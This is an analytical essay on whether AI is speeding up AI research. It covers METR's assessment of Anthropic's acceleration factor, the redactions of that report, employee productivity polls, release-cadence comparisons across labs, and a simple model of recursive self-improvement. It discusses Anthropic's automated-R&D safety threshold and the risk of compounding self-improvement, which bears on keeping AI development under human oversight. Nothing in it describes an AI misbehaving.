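The public version of the assessment centres on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on METR's chart, gives the new rate as about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15.

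The factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR has two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the later rise isn't real progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

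METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR finds such an acceleration surprising because research gets harder as it advances and depends heavily on computing power, so a doubling would probably require a very large increase in some other input.

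METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the added speed, not 80% of Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic's speed has risen from 1 to 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2) and provides 40% of its present progress. If the total acceleration were only 1.3, the same calculation would give a factor of 1.2 for AI alone, and if it were 3, a factor of 2.1.

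METR is more confident in ruling out one cause of the acceleration, faster growth in the computing power used for training. That makes it harder to explain the past year by a sudden increase in training budgets, as Todd did for Mythos Preview. But more money could still have contributed by paying for experiments and staff. METR saw data on staffing and still attributed the largest part of the acceleration to AI, though outsiders can't reconstruct how it reached that division.

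### What this means for release dates

At first sight, METR's estimate fits Anthropic's releases very well. The median interval between Opus versions fell from 111 days in 2025 to 60 in 2026. If the steps between versions stayed the same size, a lab working 1.2 times as fast as before would have cut the interval to 93 days, and one working twice as fast would have cut it to 56. The fit is nearly as good with Sonnet models included in 2025 and Fable models in 2026, which makes the median fall from 75 days to about 44. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic seems to have released models more often without making the steps between them much smaller.

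METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. But the intervals between Anthropic's Opus releases were shortest in spring 2026 and got longer during the months when AI's contribution should have been growing, so nobody could have detected that growth from the release dates.

METR also doesn't explain why one steady rate of progress would fit the whole period since October 2025 when it believes the main cause changed during that period. For the rate to have stayed steady, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's help grew. Alternatively, progress may have kept speeding up, but a straight line fitted to a few noisy scores doesn't show it. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, which would support the second possibility.

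Much of the recent data comes from unreleased Anthropic models, which a count of releases leaves out. According to METR, Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The two intervals average at most 61 days, which assumes that Model 2 was finished on 1 July and Model 4 on 31 October. Anthropic was therefore finishing these models at least as often as it was releasing new versions of Opus.

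The three may not be wholly separate efforts. On METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers from this that each shares a pretrained model with one of those public models. The scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI, against 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1. Its 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 equals about seven weeks of progress at the new rate, or fourteen at the old one. dprkay suspects that Model 4 belongs to the Mythos line. If so, it could be the model that Anthropic released on 9 November as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, one to ten weeks after its training ended, but this is a guess.

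### Does the acceleration show in public models?

In a post on the assessment, thezvi writes that the public models alone could also be explained by one big jump with Mythos and an otherwise constant rate of progress. Only the unreleased models rule out that explanation. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, also thinks the acceleration becomes visible only when the unreleased models are included.

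The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist says the opposite in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, arguing that Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025 and that the ordinary ECI is enough to show it.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best public score was 130 points in June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), about 150 in November 2025 (Opus 4.5) and 162.5 in June 2026 (Fable 5). It rose by 14 points a year in the first period and by 23 in the second, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Opus 5, released in late July, didn't beat Fable 5. Extending the second period to Opus 5's release lowers its rate to 19 points a year, about 1.35 times the rate in the first period.

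The public scores show Anthropic speeding up, but by less than METR's central estimate, and the result depends on one or two models. The scores can't show whether this was a jump or a lasting change. dprkay redrew METR's chart with help from Opus 5.5 and found that a jump at Mythos doesn't fit the data well, internal models included, unless it is followed by faster growth. A slope 1.63 times the earlier one after the jump fits quite well.

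None of this contradicts the straight line that Epoch AI finds for the whole industry since September 2024, because Anthropic started below that line and caught up. nostalgebraist uses this fact to argue for a rival explanation, in which each lab sped up once, by a factor of about two. The industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's, since its models held the lead at the time, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. In this explanation, the acceleration that METR measured could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

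This is a serious objection, and METR already accepts part of it in its view of late 2025. A late gain from reinforcement learning would also explain why the rate has stayed roughly constant since then, as it did at OpenAI. To answer the objection, METR would need Anthropic's internal records of which methods produced the gains and who or what developed them. METR did see data on the efficiency of training methods and on which staff contributed to progress, but the public version doesn't show the numbers.

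### What outsiders can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold progress back. METR could respond only by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. It acknowledges that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show even to METR.

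Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and reveal trade secrets. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much".

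The argument about a roadmap is reasonable, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month and chose which evidence appeared. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. thezvi praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

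Even the unredacted evidence has limits. The AECI consists of well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's earlier rate of progress may also have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look high. But METR also says that the AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world effects grew.

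METR also studied only Anthropic. Another lab that used AI as heavily could have gained more or less from it, depending on its methods and bottlenecks.

### Anthropic's own figures

In an August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further improvement.

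The private version that METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. It suggested that telling the public "roughly two" would have been more informative than "not yet", and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports.

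| Date in 2026 | Source | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Below 2 |
| August | Private Risk Report | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| September | System card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | System card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| November | METR, from AECI scores | 1.9 |

The last three rows don't show AI's help growing from month to month. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR added new models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A few extra scores raised the factor by 0.2.

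The figures also measure different things. The Risk Report compares Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compares present progress with past progress, whatever the cause. If METR is right about the doubling and the 80%, AI alone makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which is "not yet" a factor of two. Anthropic's wording in August and METR's doubling in November can therefore both be correct, although METR's calculation of 1.97 suggests that Anthropic had reason to say something closer to two.

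The difference matters for the doubling threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must be a plausible cause of the doubling, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic says in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

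An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of the speed of progress and of where the company stands against its policy.

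Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR (2026) had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

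Such numbers are hard to believe if taken literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would make AI as valuable as having all technical staff think, write, code and hold meetings at four times their normal speed, and calls this very unlikely. Todd's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.4, also casts doubt on them. Under this formula, AI would have to make staff about 3.6 times as productive to speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, and making them 12 times as productive would speed it up by a factor of 2.7. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with employees overstating their gains threefold.

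Anthropic's figures for code have a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and finds that a researcher's total output more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried (Kwa 2026). By Todd's formula, doubling output would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption about the code is generous, since agents can easily write more than a task needs.

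Anthropic also estimates, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research as a whole in mid-2027. But the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects and people check every result, the company may save much less than a quarter of its time. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had audited an earlier set of such figures.

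### OpenAI's data and Naam's doubts

OpenAI has published more data on what its agents do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, who earlier tried to place Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's scale, uses this data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. He compares the length of the real tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's time horizon. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can grade them, while real work is messier.

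This weakens METR's case in one respect, since the AECI has the same bias. If models improve twice as fast on tasks with clear answers but not on messy ones, "twice as fast" describes only part of their ability. The acceleration could still be real, because Naam's data measure how long an agent can work reliably, and METR found that Anthropic's research speeds up mainly because AI assists people, not because it works alone. A researcher can save a lot of time with an agent that handles only short tasks. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

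OpenAI has also published a measure of its pretraining. It is the average surprise of a base model at text it hasn't seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln p(tokenᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. A lower result means better predictions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-5.2 hardly differed from GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. There is a huge gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and another between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

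If the chart is right, better pretraining contributed little to OpenAI's fast releases of late 2025 but a good deal to those of 2026. In that case, GPT-5.3-Codex, whose origin was otherwise unknown, was likely built on a new or much further trained base model. The measure is imperfect because scores depend on how a model splits text into tokens, and OpenAI had little unseen text to test on. The researcher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The measure can't show AI's share either, because OpenAI's computing power grew so much over the same years.

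### Can the feedback sustain itself?

A lab that doubles its speed once doesn't necessarily keep getting faster. Better models speed up research, but further progress also becomes harder, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented for METR in July 2026, models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

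Suppose a lab needs 240 days to gain 10 points on an index, and each further 10-point gain takes 1.2 times as much research as the one before.

| Each 10 points make research faster by a factor of | Days for the first 10 points | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 240 | 206 | 176 | 151 |
| 1.2 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 1.1 | 240 | 262 | 286 | 312 |

AI speeds up research in all three rows, but progress accelerates only in the first. In the second, AI's growing help exactly cancels the growing difficulty of research, so a graph of the scores would be a straight line. In the third, progress slows even though AI keeps getting more useful. More chips or staff could change the result in any row.

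Anthropic's scores since October 2025 look most like the second row, at a higher speed than before, but the period is too short to tell a straight line from a gentle upward curve. METR found no evidence that a bottleneck in methods, data or computing power would stop further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. It also sees a significant risk that the acceleration will grow. Cotra's extrapolation, in which superintelligence arrives within a year, holds only if the acceleration compounds.

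## Do the labs that rely most on AI release fastest, and how strong is that evidence?

METR's assessment covers a single lab and took 11 weeks of inside access, whereas comparing labs takes only public release dates. If AI helps to build models, the labs with the best AI should speed up more than the others. A cause that affects every lab equally, such as a published training method, can't produce that difference.

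### Mollick's comparison

In a post of 19 June, Mollick (2026) argued that if AI can improve itself "even in a very limited way", labs should release models and products at a rising pace. He included harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. He saw the pace rising at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other lab, including those that had seemed to be catching up in 2025. Mollick's argument is stronger than Cowen's because it has a comparison group, whereas Cowen extrapolated from one lab's dates.

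In early July he added, in One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, that capabilities were improving faster too. He cited tests by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute that measure how much human programming work a model can do from a single prompt. These results make it less likely that the labs were only splitting the same progress across more releases. But the tests track the best models available and don't compare rates of progress between labs.

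The argument also needs a way to measure how much each lab relies on AI without looking at how often it releases models. Otherwise, it would be using fast releases as evidence both that a lab has useful AI and that useful AI makes the lab faster. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on their use of AI. Sullivan (2026) reports in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, the Arabic version of his Fast Company article, that Claude took part in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. By the middle of that month, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked. Ranking the labs would require the same figures from Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers.

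Google's place in such a ranking matters a lot, because the long gaps between its flagship models are evidence against Mollick's prediction if Google has some of the best AI, and support it if not. According to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick*, he argued in another post that recursive self-improvement would most likely begin at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, because Meta and xAI had failed to keep up and Chinese models lagged by months.

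### The SwiftAlerts test

In *Plotting AI model release cadence*, published a day after Mollick's post, the site SwiftAlerts tested his claim on five labs. Its rule was to count each publicly available frontier or flagship model and each major new version, but not point releases or minor checkpoints, so that a lab couldn't look faster by inflating its version numbers. It didn't apply the rule strictly, since its examples include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are both point releases.

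SwiftAlerts then used each lab's number of releases in the latest four quarters, July 2025 to June 2026, as its yearly rate. Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled since 2023, and OpenAI's had more than doubled. The last column below counts releases in the same four quarters by the stricter rule used for the table of release dates.

| Lab | All releases since early 2023 (SwiftAlerts) | Latest four quarters (SwiftAlerts) | Latest four quarters (strongest line only) |
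|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Google | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead under both rules, though they swap places. Meta's count of zero is too low because it leaves out Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026.

The choice of labs affects the result more than the counting rule does. Mollick said he saw no other lab speeding up, but SwiftAlerts checked only three others. By the stricter rule, Moonshot and Zhipu each released five models in the same four quarters, as many as Anthropic. Both labs' records are too short to show whether they sped up, so these counts don't refute Mollick. But they show that a lab can release as often as Anthropic without leading in AI.

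SwiftAlerts warns that release cadence is "a proxy, not proof", and that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would also speed up releases. It doesn't claim that models improve on their own. A released model doesn't learn between versions, but Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to write training and testing software for the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers use Codex in the same way. SwiftAlerts calls this "offline RSI", or recursive self-improvement that happens through the organisation and takes effect only with the next release.

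It offers two further signs of such a loop, but both work better as rival explanations. One is more efficient computing. Tri Dao's FlashAttention-4, software for a central step in these models' calculations, used 71% of the capacity of Nvidia's B200 chip in March 2026. Software like this can shorten training at any lab that adopts it. The other is researchers moving between labs. In the week of Mollick's post, Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models, joined OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Researchers that good would speed up a lab even if it used no AI agents.

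The size of the speed-up is also hard to explain by AI's help alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. At 1.2 times, a lab with five releases a year would make six, a difference that a single change to the launch schedule could hide or produce. A tripling is too large for AI's help alone to explain. Even if AI makes Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, as METR's estimates imply, two releases a year would become 3.4, and reaching six would also require smaller steps between releases or more resources.

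### The rest of 2026

Mollick's claim would be less convincing if the two leading labs stopped speeding up their releases, or if labs with weaker AI sped up just as much. Both happened to some extent in the months after his post.

Meta changed the most. After Muse Spark, it released version 1.1 on 9 July, 1.2 on 5 August and 1.3 on 2 September, then the stronger Muse Wonder on 12 October. The intervals between the five releases were 92, 27, 28 and 40 days. Willison observed that Meta was releasing a new model every month, each materially better than the last, at least at drawing a pelican on a bicycle, his informal test.

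xAI sped up as well. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* dates Grok 4.3 to 30 April, 4.5 to 8 July, 4.6 to 12 August and 4.7 to 21 September, which gives intervals of 69, 35 and 40 days. Google updated its Flash models at shrinking intervals over the same summer.

The evidence from Chinese labs is mixed. Zhipu took 63 days to go from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 and another 97 to release GLM-5.4 on 23 November. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 99 days after Kimi K3, its longest gap between releases that year.

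The next table shows how many models each lab would have released from 1 July to 23 November 2026 if it had kept to its pace of the previous twelve months. That period is 40% of a year, so a lab that released five models in the previous twelve months would have released two.

| Lab | Releases, July 2025 – June 2026 | Expected by 23 Nov at the same pace | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 2.4 | 3 |
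| Anthropic (Opus) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Google | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Meta | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Moonshot | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Zhipu | 5 | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly changed pace, while Meta and Google released more often than before. DeepSeek's count of zero leaves out several updates, because it revised V4-Pro under the old name and gave a new number only to the cheaper Flash model. Anthropic's pace rises if Fable counts alongside Opus. That gives it six releases in the earlier year and four since July, compared with the 2.4 that would have matched its earlier pace. The counts are so small that one launch more or less would change most of these comparisons, but the two labs that Mollick named no longer stand out.

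Automatic trackers seem to show an even broader speed-up. LM Market Cap compares each lab's release rate over the last 90 days with its long-run rate, and in early November it classed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba as accelerating. By its figures, DeepSeek was releasing models at 2.4 times its long-run rate, Google at twice its rate and Anthropic at only 1.3 times. xAI appeared to be slowing down.

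These labels are poor evidence for or against Mollick's claim. The tracker counts five OpenAI models as 20 releases in those 90 days. It lists each model in a standard and a Pro version, then lists both again for batch use, where customers accept slower answers at a lower price. It also counts four Anthropic models as eight releases and splits Meta into two companies.

A lab doesn't need especially good AI to release many models either. The tracker that Keenable used lists 32 releases from the French lab Mistral and 27 from Anthropic. Yet Mistral took about ten months to go from Mistral Large 3 to a preview of Large 4 in October 2026, and Willison judged the preview to be perhaps six months behind the frontier.

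### Are the same tools open to every lab?

The releases at Meta, xAI and Google could still fit the idea behind Mollick's argument if those labs also use AI to develop their models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their coding agents, so engineers at other companies can use them. Other labs also build their own, such as Meta, which released a coding agent called Muse Code together with Muse Spark 1.2 and trained the two to work with each other. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), xAI and Microsoft have also presented plans for more automated AI development. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

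Comparing labs shows only the extra speed a lab gains from having better AI than its rivals. If AI sped up every lab by half, the comparison would look the same as if AI had sped up none of them.

Access isn't equal, though. Anthropic's staff could use the company's unreleased models for months while everybody else worked with older ones. Anthropic has also restricted what outsiders can do with its released models. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes limits on using them to develop AI, which the company justifies by citing recent models' ability to speed up their own development. In a thread that Willison reproduces, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that such limits let the frontier advance while the imbalance of power grows. He wants everyone to have access to AI that helps build AI. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid showing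 others how to go faster, so it evidently thinks rivals still lack some of what makes it fast.

Other labs' use of coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI can explain some of their speed-up. But release dates can't test the theory that AI is speeding up its own development if observers use it after the fact to explain both Anthropic and OpenAI pulling ahead and other labs keeping up. The dates would be better evidence if observers had predicted how soon other labs would speed up after a strong coding agent went on sale. Meta and xAI sped up in July 2026, about five months after GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 came out. That delay is plausible, but nobody predicted it, and Meta's speed-up could also reflect its new research team and its need to catch up.

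The leading labs may also have been moving faster than their releases suggest. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) described the frontier on 19 August as "sort of paused" and pointed to the White House's plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. OpenAI released no flagship between 9 July and 3 September, and Anthropic released none between 24 July and 1 September, while Meta, xAI, Google, DeepSeek and Zhipu released or updated models in August. The labs with the strongest models had the most reason to hold them back, which works against the pattern Mollick expected.

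### Labs with better AI also have more money

Comparing labs removes the effects of causes they share, but not of causes that differ between them. Suppose the interval between releases falls from 120 days to 60 at a lab with excellent AI, and from 120 to 90 at a lab with ordinary AI. A shared cause, such as a training method both labs adopted, could explain the 30-day drop they have in common. Better AI could explain all of the first lab's additional 30-day drop, but so could a second research team or more pressure from a rival.

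At Anthropic and OpenAI, these causes were present at the same time. A model that is good at programming helps the lab's own engineers, but it also sells well, and the revenue pays for chips and staff. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, when the company was also hiring quickly. The two companies also compete for many of the same business customers. The group that sped up contains only these two labs, so no statistical method can separate the effects of AI, money, staff and rivalry.

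A cause that affects every lab can also make one seem to speed up more than another if it reaches them at different times. If Anthropic got the gains from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggests, a comparison made in 2026 would show Anthropic speeding up more, for a reason that has little to do with how much AI it used.

Labs where the possible causes of fast releases don't all occur together are more informative. Google had money and strong AI but released flagships slowly, and Meta released none for a year after Llama 4 despite its large budget. Moonshot waited 99 days to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each. A lab can evidently reach the leading group while its releases slow down.

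Another comparison is within one lab over time, where management and customers stay roughly the same. According to Sullivan, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its employees worked before June 2026, but for more than three times as many by mid-August. The intervals between OpenAI's flagship releases didn't clearly shorten as agent use grew. Those ending in July, September and November were 77, 56 and 75 days. This test is also weak, because an agent's running time doesn't measure useful work, and the government's hold on GPT-5.6 and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra both affected the release dates.

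### What each cause predicts

The time between releases alone is weak evidence for any particular cause, because all of the possible causes can shorten it. They would differ more in how they affect the size of the improvement from one release to the next and the time between new base models.

| Cause | Intervals between releases | Gain per release | Time between new base models | Differences between labs |
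|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Shorter, or unchanged if the lab builds better models instead | Unchanged or larger | Shorter, if AI also speeds up research and pretraining | Biggest speed-up where AI helps most, unless all labs have equally good tools |
| More post-training per base model | Shorter | Large at first, then smaller | Unchanged or longer | Each lab speeds up when it adopts the methods |
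| Competition | Shorter, with launches in clusters | Smaller, if labs stop waiting for big improvements | Unchanged | Biggest among labs with the same customers |
| Naming and tiers | Shorter after a change of policy, then steady | Smaller | Unchanged | Depends on each lab's policy |
| Money and computing power | Shorter with more teams, unchanged with bigger models | Unchanged or larger | Shorter with more teams | Biggest where budgets grow fastest |

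Mollick grouped OpenAI and Anthropic together, but their faster releases fit different rows of the table. OpenAI's gains between releases on Epoch AI's index became smaller, which more post-training, competition or changes in naming would cause. Anthropic released more often without its gains shrinking much, which suggests AI assistance or money.

Public data can hardly distinguish the effect of AI assistance from the effect of money. Both explanations predict almost the same results in the first three columns, and the last column doesn't help much because the lab with the fastest-growing revenue is also among the heaviest users of AI. This makes it especially important that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, though not other spending, as the cause at Anthropic.

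### How far should the evidence change a belief?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It compares how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true with how probable it would be if the explanation were false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if AI is speeding up development) ÷ P(evidence if it is not).

A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference. Multiplying the odds of a belief by the ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who thinks AI acceleration is 50% likely starts with odds of 1 to 1, and a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%.

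The probabilities in the next two examples are invented. Suppose we know only that the intervals between releases have shortened. If AI is speeding up development, the probability of seeing this is high, say 0.9. But post-training, competition, naming and money could also shorten the intervals, so the probability without AI acceleration is 0.7. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3.

Suppose that the intervals between new *base* models have shortened and that each new base model still brings as large a gain as before. If AI is accelerating development, I would put the probability of this at 0.5, because a lab might instead use the saved time to build better models. If AI is not accelerating development, I would put it at 0.1, because renaming models or post-training an old base more often wouldn't produce this result, which leaves mainly money and luck as explanations. On these estimates,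 the result is five times as likely with AI acceleration as without it (0.5 ÷ 0.1).

| Belief in AI acceleration beforehand | After seeing shorter intervals | After seeing shorter base-model intervals with undiminished gains |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 56% |
| 50% | 56% | 83% |
| 80% | 84% | 95% |

The second kind of evidence is much stronger because rival causes seldom produce it, even though AI acceleration makes it less probable than the first (0.5 against 0.9). The ratio depends heavily on the 0.1 probability that rival causes alone would produce this evidence. Labs' budgets grew enormously between 2023 and 2026, so a reader might think that money alone raises that probability to 0.25. The ratio then falls to 2, and a belief of 50% rises only to 67%.

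With the same invented numbers, failing to find shorter release intervals at a lab would be stronger evidence than finding them, as long as delays or a decision to build bigger models hadn't distorted the lab's release dates. The ratio would be 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third, which would lower a belief of 50% to 25%.

Shorter intervals at several labs are weaker evidence than they would be if the labs were independent. The labs copy one another's methods, rush to answer one another's launches and raise money in the same boom, so a single shared cause could have shortened the intervals at all of them. Multiplying together a ratio of 1.3 for each of six labs gives about 4.5, almost as strong as the evidence from base models, but that calculation assumes independence. With a shared cause, the combined ratio could be barely higher than for one lab.
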